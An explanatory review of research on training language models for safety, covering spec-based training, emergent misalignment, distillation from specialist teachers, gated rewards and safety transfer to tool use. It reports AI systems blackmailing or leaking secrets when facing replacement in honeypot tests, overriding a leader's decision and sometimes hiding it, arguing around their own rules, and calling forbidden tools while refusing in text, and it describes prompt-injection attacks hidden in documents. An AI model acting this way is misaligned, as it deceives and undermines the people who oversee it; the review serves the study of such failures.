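Qwen then checked its own work. A pair had to agree with the spec, its rubrics had to separate good answers from bad ones, and Qwen had to fail at least one item when it tried the prompts. If a pair failed a check, Qwen could revise it and try again. This left 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts, all single-turn chats without tools.

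For SFT, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the spec in view. The researchers discarded any that broke part of the spec, kept the one that best satisfied the rubric, and trained Qwen on both its reasoning and its answer. For RL, they scored each answer by

reward = share of rubric items satisfied × share of spec sections satisfied.

An answer that satisfies four of five rubric items and six of the spec's eight sections would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Neither version used capability examples.

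| Test | Qwen before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment: unethical actions, % | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| InstrumentalEval: power-seeking responses, % | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused, % | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
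| GPQA-Diamond: science questions correct, % | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| MMLU-Pro: general knowledge questions correct, % | 86.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| IFEval: prompts with all instructions followed, % | 91.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

Agentic Misalignment puts an email agent in honeypot scenarios where it faces replacement and can resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with tools. Both involve many steps, so the training transferred from short chats to a quite different format. The losses in capability were small. SFT lowered scores by 3.2 points on science questions and 2.1 on general knowledge, and RL lowered scores by 3.1 points on following instructions.

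SFT did as well as RL on AgentHarm and better on the honeypots and power-seeking. This may be because SFT trained Qwen directly on reasoning about the spec, while RL scored only its final answers. Qwen's private reasoning referred to particular sections of the spec after SFT, but discussed ethical issues more generally after RL.

The reward also needed both the spec score and the rubric score. RL with the spec score alone raised Qwen's harm score on AgentHarm from 22.6 to 26.7. Using only the rubric score lowered it to 16.1 but did not improve the honeypot results much. A general judgement about whether an answer fits the spec may be too vague to guide training, although that would explain a lack of progress better than a rise in harm. The results suggest that principles work best when someone has worked out what they require in particular cases.

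#### What the other training methods achieved

STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety examples that Wang and colleagues selected, did less well. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on it and about 900 harmless examples, Qwen still acted unethically in 27.2% of the honeypot runs. Size alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers developed each of the 935 scenarios only once, giving at most 1,870 prompts, the SFT version's rate was 9.8%. Developing each scenario twice reduced the rate to 1.1%, and more data brought no further gain.

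Wang and colleagues had also trained their models to reason about a written policy before answering, so this is not a comparison between reasons and bare demonstrations. Their examples mostly taught a model to handle harmful requests, while SIGMA included dilemmas about the model's own conduct. The content of those dilemmas may explain much of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler form of deliberative alignment, in which Qwen wrote 14,976 prompts without the spec, rubrics or checking process. SFT on its reasoning about the spec reduced unethical actions from 79.1% to 11.6%, most of the improvement that SIGMA achieved. SIGMA's more elaborate prompts and selection of answers lowered the rate further, to 3.8%.

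### How narrow training could change general character

Advice about a power grid has little in common with blackmail, so training on it can't have taught Claude specifically how to act in a blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues think it had a more general effect. In pretraining, a model learns to write as many kinds of character, including the ruthless AIs of science fiction. Later training teaches it to write usually as a helpful, well-behaved character, but in an unfamiliar situation it may revert to one of the others. Data that shows how a good character thinks could strengthen that character in all situations.

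Some evidence for this comes from one of the honeypots, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. The instructions and the opportunity were otherwise the same, so some of the model's good behaviour seems to depend on whether it is playing the character its safety training shaped.

The best-known evidence that narrow data can change general character comes from training that made models worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the response contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that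 AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*.

When Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment either. They therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind a response as well as from its content. Giving a user code with a hidden flaw implies malice in a way that providing a flawed example on request does not.

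Other researchers have looked for this character inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature associated with a "toxic persona", and that this feature then became active on prompts unrelated to code. A feature that represents good character could spread the effects of ethical advice in the same way, but neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues looked for one.

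Emergent misalignment supports the idea that narrow data can change general character, but also shows that this doesn't require stated reasons. The insecure responses contained only code, without comments or explanation. Evidently, a demonstration alone can be enough when the action makes the motive plain. Refusals may be less informative, because a kind person, a timid one and one who fears punishment could all refuse the same request. If so, an explanation helps by making the motive clear, and may help most when the action alone is ambiguous.

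The comparison also suggests two limits. Misaligned answers became more common when the format of the test questions resembled the training data, for example when they asked for an answer in code. Good character might similarly be stronger in situations that look like the safety data. The research on persona features also found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce misalignment. If good data worked the same way, safety data that made up a small share of the examples in a large mixture might change a model's character very little. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the advice in a separate step.

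### How much the reasons themselves contribute

The experiments with Claude changed the quality of the responses as well as their reasoning. The best instructions told Claude to be honest, respect rules and defer to people, so they probably also changed its tone and the actions it considered. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompts and chosen actions fixed and vary only the explanation. It could compare good reasons with no reasons and with irrelevant passages of the same length.

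Two experiments come closer to this by varying the written principles. Zhang and colleagues generated responses with different versions of their spec. A version with detailed rules worked about as well as one that explained the values behind its principles, while a version with only the principles' titles reduced misalignment less. Detailed guidance evidently helped even without an explanation of why the rules were right.

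Khursheed and colleagues tested the same question with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reason for the rules, another said the model must follow them because they were in its constitution, and the last derived them from a commitment to American interests. For each constitution, they trained a version of the model on documents about it, then on the model's own answers that followed it, and then with RL. The three versions differed little in tests of misalignment, honesty and capability.

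These results count against the strongest form of the view, but they don't refute it. Khursheed and colleagues' third constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, a rather odd reason that leaves out the people who might be hurt. The study also used one small model, with a single training run for each constitution. And all three versions of the model learned from answers that included reasoning about the rules, so all three had practised applying a principle and differed in the motive they were given.

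That practice may matter more than the motive. When Zhang and colleagues switched off Qwen's private reasoning after SFT, the rate of unethical actions rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. This was still much lower than the original model's 84.0% without reasoning, so the training had also changed how the model acts when it doesn't reason first. But much of the benefit depended on the model reasoning through the dilemma before acting. A developer that runs the same model with less reasoning, to save time or money, could lose much of it.

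### Familiar tests and new situations

The most impressive results come from a few honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results over three kinds of scenario, and Zhang and colleagues used a different set of three that also included blackmail. The tests' format was new, but both training sets covered partly similar moral problems. Anthropic's pipeline started from a description of AIs taking extreme action to advance their interests, and a third of SIGMA's sources of danger concerned a model tempted to misbehave.

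The original scenarios are also becoming less useful as tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that four models from different developers refused to carry out the published blackmail scenario under ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and called for harder and less public tests. Kutasov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using models whose pretraining predated the scenarios' publication. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often Qwen recognised that it was being tested, which they list as a question for future work.

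Claude models still misbehave in some newer test situations. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI research agent that objects on moral grounds to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project's leader overrules the agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaves in Anthropic's original honeypots, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

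These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. They do show a problem for training that relies on moral reasoning, because a model can reason its way to an action that nobody authorised. Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also intervened openly in a quarter to a half of their runs, so the methods may not be the cause of this behaviour. Open intervention is better than blackmail or secret sabotage, but the developer still has an agent that sometimes overrides its instructions.

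Anthropic also tested its own models against its own constitution, and its researchers warn that other companies may not get the same results. SIGMA partly answers this concern, since a different team found a large effect in another developer's model. But SIGMA used a spec adapted from Anthropic's constitution and a honeypot test from Anthropic's researchers. It is good evidence that the method works on another model, but weaker evidence that it works with other principles or in other situations.

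### When the reward favours breaking the rules

A model that has learned good principles may still abandon them if later training rewards it for doing so. Khursheed and colleagues used RL to reward their models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Halfway through, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a test, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same RL. By the end, the rates were about the same.

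The principles still appeared in the constitution-trained models' harmful answers. In 92% of those answers, the models first argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The constitution-trained models had learned rules that they could then argue around, but a human or automated monitor could notice those arguments.

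*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem with a more ordinary goal, persuasion. Models were trained on demonstrations of acceptable persuasion, then with RL that rewarded only success. They soon returned to unacceptable tactics, though those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations still behaved better than models at the same stage of RL that had seen no demonstrations. When the prompt listed the forbidden tactics, a model could show in its reasoning that it knew the list and still use those tactics in its answer. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that reward cheating. Better explanations in the safety data can't make up for capability training that rewards the opposite behaviour.

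## The view that safety should be trained separately and merged in

Some developers train several copies of a model separately, such as one for maths and another for safety, and then combine what the copies have learned. Arguments over the safety share usually assume that one model learns everything in a single run, where each batch holds a limited number of examples, and separate training avoids part of that conflict. Each team can use as much data as its subject needs, and may be able to improve its copy later without retraining the others.

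### Too many subjects in one batch

NVIDIA turned to specialist models after training one model with RL on many kinds of environment at once. Each batch held 8,192 attempts, 16 per prompt, so it covered only 512 prompts across about fifteen areas, such as safety, software engineering and office work. An equal split would give each area about 34 prompts per batch, and doubling the number of areas would halve that. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives this kind of dilution, and the difficulty of balancing so many domains, as the reason for training specialists.

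The order of training can also weaken safety. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that safety often has no RL data with answers that a program can check. A model may therefore learn safety during SFT and then lose some of it during RL on maths and code.

Training separate specialist models doesn't stop domains from interfering with each other if the developer combines the models badly. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), averaging the specialists' parameters or fine-tuning a model on one domain after another leads to a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse.

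### Multi-teacher distillation in Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's solution is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The specialists are the teachers, the model that learns from them is the student, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself. The process has six steps:

1. NVIDIA trains the student with SFT and then with RL on all the environments.
2. It trains more than ten teachers, each with its own data and methods, in areas such as science, coding, search and agentic safety.
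3. It briefly fine-tunes the student on data like the teachers' own, so that the student's answers become more like theirs.
4. The student answers prompts from every domain, with 1,024 prompts per batch and one attempt at each. For every token, the teacher for that domain supplies the probability that it would have written the same one.
5. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
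6. NVIDIA trains new versions of some teachers, starting from the improved student, and distils once more.

The student's parameters change so as to increase

sum over domains i of λᵢ × average of Σ [log P(token | teacher i) − log P(token | student)],

where the inner sum runs over the tokens of an answer. Suppose an agent reads a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to export the customer list, and the student begins to call the export tool. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the signal is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −2.3, which pushes the student away from the call. Ordinary RL would typically give one score to the whole attempt, with much less information about where it went wrong.

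The weight λᵢ controls how often prompts from domain i appear or how much they count. The λ for the safety domain is therefore still a safety share, and NVIDIA doesn't give its value. But this weight may be easier to choose than the share in a single RL run, because each prompt provides much more information.

In areas that no specialist covers, an earlier copy of the student acts as the teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that learning from new teachers can erode what a student already knows, and that this "self-teacher" counteracts the loss.

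#### The agentic safety teacher

One of NVIDIA's teachers specialises in resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In each training task, the user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read a document, such as a résumé or a medical note. The document contains a hidden instruction to use a different, sensitive tool. The goal of each attack is an unauthorised action, a change to data, denial of service or data theft. NVIDIA had one model rewrite each hidden instruction until a second model obeyed it, and kept only the successful attacks.

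A program then checks the agent's tool calls and counts the attack as resisted if the agent didn't call the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. This check is objective, and a well-written answer can't influence it. However, an agent that stopped working would also pass, so a developer needs to check separately that the agent completed the user's task. The attacks may also be too weak to test the final model, Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, because they only had to fool Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion.

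#### What the student learned from its teachers

NVIDIA measured how much of the gap between the student and each teacher the distillation closed:

gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before).

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: finding information online | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| OmniScience: avoiding made-up answers | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
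| Terminal Bench 2.0: work in a computer terminal | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

None of the benchmarks in this comparison or in NVIDIA's final evaluation measures resistance to prompt injection or harmful requests, so the published results don't show how much the student learned from the agentic safety teacher. The OmniScience score comes closest to such evidence, because it rewards the model for declining to answer when it doesn't know.

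The small gain on Humanity's Last Exam suggests a weakness in the method, which is that a teacher can only score what the student writes. NVIDIA thinks this teacher's advantage came partly from lines of reasoning that the student rarely produces. Safety training could have the same problem. If a student never checks for a backup before deleting a file, its teacher has little chance to reinforce checking.

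The brief fine-tuning in step 3 can bring the student's behaviour closer to the teachers'. On a test of office work, the student scored 46.7 with it and 35.3 without it. But *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) objects that this step needs data from all the domains, which the developer must balance again, and recommends starting from a merged model instead. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on the teachers' recorded answers works as well as on-policy distillation, and that merging the teachers' parameters recovers most of the gains. Simpler methods may be enough in some cases.

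### Three specialists in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI combined its three specialist models, one for STEM and competitive coding, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety, by training a final model to imitate a selection of their recorded answers. It collected answers from the STEM and agentic specialists at several points in their training, kept more than one correct answer to each problem, and filtered them only lightly. It filtered the helpfulness and safety specialist's answers more strictly, using other models and simple rules to check for style, structure and known defects as well as correctness.

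*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) describes a trade-off between training on recorded answers and on-policy distillation. Recorded answers cover only situations a teacher encountered, while on-policy distillation can also correct a student in situations it gets into by itself. But on-policy distillation takes more resources, especially for agents, because the student has to work in a live environment during training. The broader coverage could matter for safety, since an agent that has just made a mistake may be in a situation a careful teacher never reached.

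Microsoft AI trained its specialists separately, but the combined model still had to train on safety and capability data together. The company therefore had to choose proportions for both the SFT mixture and the light RL stage that followed. The RL stage used a version of the helpfulness and safety recipe, with a little STEM and coding data and sequences of up to 128,000 tokens to preserve reasoning ability.

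### Rewards that give safety priority

A developer also has to balance safety against other qualities within a single answer. Taking a weighted average of the scores, the obvious method, allows good writing to make up for unsafe content. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a harmful request, and the reward is 70% quality and 30% safety.

| Invented answer | Quality | Safety | Weighted average | Reward with a safety gate |
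|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unsafe | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Many RL methods reinforce attempts that score above their group's average. The weighted rewards average 0.62, so training would make the unsafe answer slightly more likely and the curt refusal less likely. A safety gate like Microsoft AI's gives the unsafe answer the minimum reward, which is 0 here. The average then falls to 0.41, so training makes both refusals more likely and the unsafe answer less likely.

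A safety weight of 40% would also rank the curt refusal above the unsafe answer in this example. In practice, it's hard to find one weight that always works, because the scores use different scales and their spread varies from prompt to prompt. Microsoft AI's audit found that 87.8% of non-compliant responses scored 3 or more, and that the expected safety score correlated at only about 0.3 with the judgement of whether a response complied with the policy. The gate therefore uses the compliance judgement instead of the score.

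For some other prompts, Microsoft AI uses lexicographic rewards, which rank criteria in order of importance. A less important score counts only when all the attempts in a group tie on the more important one. For example, if only two of four attempts follow the user's formatting instruction, only that difference affects training. Differences in writing quality can affect training if all four follow it. The scale of each score no longer matters, because the method only compares attempts within the group.

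These rewards give safety priority instead of a share, but only on the prompts that the model sees. The model learns nothing about harmful requests from a gate if the data contains none, or if none of its attempts is unsafe. The gate also makes refusal a safe choice, so Microsoft AI separately scores whether each response engages with the request as much as it should. The gate also depends on the safety judge, because an unsafe response that the judge misses receives the ordinary weighted reward.

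### A separate expert inside the model

Morrison and colleagues kept the specialists as distinct parts of the final model. They used a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which some layers have several parallel versions, called experts, and a small router decides how much each expert contributes to each token. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained new experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code experts went through mid-training, SFT and RL, while the tool-use and safety experts had only SFT. They then combined the four with a frozen copy of the original layers and trained the router on 5% of the SFT data.

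| Model | Safety | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| Separate experts, combined | 94.0 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| Retrained on everything, without mid-training | 92.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 47.8 |
| Retrained on everything, with mid-training | 90.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 50.5 |

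The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning. Separate training gave the best safety score of these four, but its lead over the retrained models was only 1.2 and 3.6 points. Morrison and colleagues see this lead as a sign that separate training prevents maths and code RL from eroding safety. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and a model they trained on the new domains in sequence still scored 93.1 for safety. The combined model also lost about ten points in chat, twice as much as the retrained models.

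Separate training has a clearer advantage in maintenance. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed safety by only 0.3. Adding the safety expert last raised safety from 74.9 to 94.0, with little effect on maths or tool use. A developer with a single model would have to retrain it on all the domains for each update. But every new expert makes the merged model larger and more expensive to run.

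Even the separately trained safety expert needed some general data, so the developer still has to choose how much to include. When trained only on safety examples, the expert scored 96.9 for safety but 19.8 in chat. Adding general examples lowered its safety score to 94.6 and raised its chat score to 38.1.

Simply averaging the parameters of separately trained models worked much worse. When the models had gone through mid-training, the averaged model scored 6.5 overall and barely functioned. Without mid-training it scored 36.9, so averaging seems to depend on the models staying fairly similar.

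### Keeping safety updates away from skills

Another approach keeps one model but limits how safety training changes it. LoRA does this by training only a small set of added parameters. Mou and colleagues use linear algebra to explain why their Qwen model kept its maths skill when they trained it with LoRA. A layer responds strongly to some directions in its input and weakly to others. A safety update should interfere very little with existing skills if it responds to directions at right angles to the ones that matter most for those skills.

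On a scale where zero means a right angle, this overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA also changed the model's internal activity less than ordinary fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the right angles preserved the skills.

Mou and colleagues also tested whether a developer could keep adding such patches as new attacks appear. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. On one test, the success rate of attacks on Qwen fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7% and finally 14.6%, while Qwen's maths score fell by only one point. But the attacks were a fixed collection, and real attackers would adapt to each patch.

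#### Gradient projection compared with replay

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply the idea of right angles directly to each training step. They estimate which directions of change would affect general skills and remove those directions from the safety update. If g is the gradient for safety, which determines the direction of the update, and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that affect general skills, the method uses

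g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

For example, if g is (3, 4) and the skill direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model still moves towards safety, but a small step now has almost no effect on the protected skill.

The researchers estimated two such directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, from up to 200 examples each. They compared this method with replay, the usual remedy, which mixed 10,000 general examples into 10,000 safety examples. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO, and higher is better in every column.

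| Training | StrongReject: resisting harmful requests | SimpleQA: factual questions | IFEval: following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.33 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 |
| Safety data with replay | 46.9 | 3.29 | 62.9 |
| Safety data with projection | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 |

Replay restored the model's factual accuracy but removed most of the gain in safety, while projection preserved both. With SFT instead of DPO, projection lowered the StrongReject score from 90.5 to 87.4, and replay lowered it to 70.4. The SFT run took 1 hour 49 minutes with safety data alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

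Projection protects only the skills that the developer chooses to measure. When Sun and colleagues used the helpfulness direction alone, the SimpleQA score recovered only to 1.94. The directions also go out of date as the model changes, and without regular updates the method lost most of its benefit.

Their results also cast doubt on LoRA as a general solution. SFT with LoRA lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.4, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.3. Mou and colleagues used different safety data and did not include this benchmark, so LoRA may preserve some skills much better than others.

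### Whether safety reaches the other specialists' tasks

Separate training could protect benchmark scores but still leave safe behaviour tied to the situations in the safety expert's training data. Experiments with this approach don't rule this out, because they tested safety mainly with written requests. Morrison and colleagues trained their safety expert on the same three collections of chat prompts that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and trained a different expert to use tools. They didn't test harmful requests with tools available, where the router might rely more on the tool-use expert.

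Distillation can have the same weakness, depending on which teacher supervises which task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher scores the student's work. If only the agentic teacher scores agentic tasks, the alignment teacher cannot correct an unsafe tool call, and the student learns to be about as cautious as the agentic teacher.

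Microsoft AI similarly made its safety gate part of training its helpfulness and safety specialist. For general tool use, it rewarded the agentic specialist based on the final state of the environment, the final answer and how efficiently the model used tools. A damaging action might lower this reward, but only if the grader checked for the damage.

NVIDIA's agentic safety teacher comes closest to answering the objection, since it learned from tool-use tasks in several kinds of business. But it covers attacks hidden in documents, not cases where an agent deletes the wrong files while following an honest request. NVIDIA also distilled most agentic tasks one turn at a time, because training on full tasks was inefficient. The student therefore had less practice noticing and correcting its own earlier mistakes.

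Safe habits might still spread between domains once they are in the same model. Nemotron 3 Ultra did better than its teacher at terminal work, especially on data science tasks, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests the model may have drawn on what it learned from office work. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data also improved behaviour in a very different setting. But the models that Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested often refused a request in chat and then carried it out with a tool, so a developer can't assume safety will spread.

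A more cautious developer could have the safety teacher score some of the agentic tasks, or build safety checks into every specialist's environments. Either way, safety training would cover more tasks, but the developer would again have to decide how much of each specialist's training to devote to safety.

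## Whether more varied safety data improves behaviour in new settings

More varied safety data improves behaviour in some new settings, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the variety itself. Researchers who add a new kind of safety data usually also add more data overall, or change two kinds of variety at once. The results also differ between kinds of variety, so a developer can't assume that adding languages, for instance, will make a model more careful with tools.

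### Seven kinds of variety

The table lists seven ways safety data can vary. The last column shows how close this section's experiments come to changing one of them while holding the amount of data fixed.

| Kind of variety | Example of adding it | Amount of data held fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of harm | Refusals about fraud as well as weapons | Yes, by number of examples |
| Wording | Ten styles of refusal instead of one sentence | Partly: same prompts, but responses of different lengths |
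| Language | The same refusals in Swahili | No: more languages generally meant more data |
| Conversation format | Harmful requests spread over several turns | No: the datasets differed in size and method |
| Presence of tools | The same request with an email tool available | Nearly: same user requests, but different system prompts too |
| Length of task | A job of fifteen steps instead of two | No |
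| The model's role | Advising a person who faces a dilemma, instead of facing it | No: the content changed too |

The evidence on topics comes from Li and colleagues, who compared equally large sets of prompts and found that covering more safety-related features made a model safer. Their selection probably varied the wording as well as the topic. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* starts from a similar hypothesis and selects a small set of safety examples, fixed in size, from different categories of harm.

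*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has an unusually clean design for studying varied wording. Its four datasets use the same harmful prompts but increasingly varied responses: one fixed sentence, ten stock refusals, a model's own safe answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. The datasets still differ in token count, however, because a full answer is much longer than a stock refusal. The experiment also tests a theory about how readily a model returns to its earlier behaviour, rather than how it behaves in a new setting.

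### The gap in Claude 4's safety data

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a coverage gap in safety data. After Claude 4 models chose blackmail in honeypot evaluations, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: that the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that capability training had had a harmful side effect, or that the safety data had left out this sort of situation. They now think the gap in the safety data was largely responsible.

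At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's RL environments for harmlessness were chats with a user, without tool calls. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it gave Claude little guidance for the blackmail scenario, where it worked alone as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story.

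Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it general chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than a model trained without the stories. Claude's behaviour also improved during RL on harmlessness environments, even when it had received no specialised safety data beforehand. If those environments had encouraged blackmail, more training on them should have made its behaviour worse.

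This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the RL run didn't include the capability environments. Describing the gap in Claude 4's safety data as "chat without tools" is also incomplete. Anthropic's advice data and SIGMA's training prompts consisted entirely of chats without tools, yet both sharply reduced misconduct in agentic honeypots. Claude 4's safety data may have been as short of moral dilemmas as it was of tools.

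### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

Kutasov and colleagues then tested variety more directly. They started with RL environments that covered many topics but had a narrow format. In most of them, the user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, and the system prompt was short or missing. The researchers added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these environments. Some of the new prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request.

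The new environments kept the same user requests, and their tools were never useful. A person was always talking to the model, so these environments did not resemble a honeypot in which an agent works alone. Even so, a model trained on a mixture of the old and new environments improved faster on the honeypots than one trained only on the old environments. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant.

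The requests didn't change, so new topics can't explain the gain. But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which mattered. The new system prompts may also have made the requests harder to refuse, so part of the benefit could come from difficulty instead of variety. A version with only the tool definitions added would help separate these effects.

There is also some doubt about what the honeypots measure. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced them, found that a model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. Training on elaborate system prompts might make a model more likely to treat any elaborate situation as a possible test, which would improve its test results more than its behaviour in ordinary use.

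Anthropic had seen a similar difference in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). A model had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks, and chat-style safety training repaired its behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies. This supports the diagnosis of Claude 4, but the evidence comes from the same company and concerns a different problem. The Claude 4 models apparently lacked training for a situation, while this model had learned something harmful that safety training had to undo.

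### From chat to agents

Other developers' models show the same gap between chat and tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields and found that they attempted forbidden tool calls while refusing the request in text, including 219 times when the system prompt stressed safety. The wording of the system prompt changed the rate of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. If models depend this much on the system prompt, varying it during training may have contributed a good deal to Anthropic's result.

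Gupta, Saha and colleagues identified a direction in the internal activity of each of five open models that was associated with refusing. Activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. When they restored it to its level in the matching chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools rather than calling them more safely. A weaker refusal signal therefore explains part of the gap between chat and tool use.

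#### Training on written refusals alone

These results come from finished models, whose developers may have used very little safety data with tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* trained seven open models on only 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, then gave each model new harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. The refusal training sometimes carried over to tool calls, and the table shows the three clearest successes.

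| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

These three models still used the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. The other four results are much less encouraging. On harmless requests, two models stopped calling the tool, another produced the same tool-call tokens over and over, and the smallest used the tool only 81% of the time.

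Training on 160 short chats can carry over to tool use, but unreliably, and the three successful models still made many harmful calls. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to tell whether the failures come from the models or from the training settings. The tool could only read a page, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on written refusals would stop an agent from sending money or deleting files.

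Fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean less harm. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B called the tool for 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to 64.5% of the rest. The researchers recommend comparing three kinds of training with equal budgets: written refusals, decisions about tool calls, and both together. That comparison would show whether a developer should use the next thousand examples to train decisions about tool calls.

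#### Training on agentic tasks

*AgentAlign* (2025) reports that few researchers had trained agents specifically for safety by 2025, and introduces a dataset for this purpose. It notes that an earlier dataset, ToolAlign, mostly covered requests for information and neglected actions that change something, such as sending an email or downloading software. The AgentAlign dataset combines refusals of harmful agentic tasks with examples of completing harmless ones over several steps.

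Later methods are more varied. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one that trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, and another that turns an agent's own failures into training examples. But most of these methods use structured tools, where the effect of a call such as "delete file" is clear from its name. An agent that controls a computer through the screen has only buttons and coordinates to work with, so the training may not transfer to that setting.

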